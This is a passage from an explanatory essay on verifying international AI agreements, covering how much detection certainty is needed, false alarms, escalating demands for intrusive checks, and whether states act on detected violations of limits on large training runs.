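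An opening may never come, and if one does, it may not be short. But a reasonable chance of a short opening is enough to justify early work, because the research costs so little compared with the chips it would help monitor. Some of the preparation would also be useful if the first agreement is modest. For instance, a state that only wanted early warning of large training runs could use the same network devices.

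### How much certainty is enough?

Perfect verification is impossible, as Wagman says, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it is also unnecessary. If A is better off with the deal than without it, a serious risk of losing the deal is enough to deter A from cheating. Repeated checks can also make detection likely even when each one is weak. If B has an independent 25 percent chance each month of noticing an illegal training run, it has an 82 percent chance of noticing one that lasts six months, though a one-month run would probably go unnoticed.

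The right standard depends on how much damage one violation could do. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when a hundred are allowed. The MIRI draft and Plan A differ over hidden compute for much the same reason.

Science alone cannot determine how much verification is enough, and opponents of an agreement can exploit this. During the test-ban debates, experts realized that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley stresses that the method was real but that its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. An opponent of an AI treaty could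 make the same argument about a training run spread over hundreds of tiny sites.

The demand for certainty can also escalate. Country A fears espionage and restricts access, which leaves country B with doubts. Critics within B use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which make A more afraid of espionage. Daley proposes testing claims about evasion before negotiating positions harden, using scenarios agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could handle the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions. He does not expect these steps to remove politics from the decision, but they would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

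B also cannot simply make its instruments more sensitive, because that could cause more false alarms. Coe and Vaynman point out that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since A might face punishment even when it complies.

A state can also demand too little. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Detection doesn't deter cheating if no one acts on it. In the example above, B needed a 25 percent chance of catching A in each period. If B detected 40 percent of violations but acted on only half of them, the effective figure would be 20 percent, and A would cheat. B also needs to detect violations quickly, because it gains little from discovering an illegal training run after A has finished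 the model and copied it.
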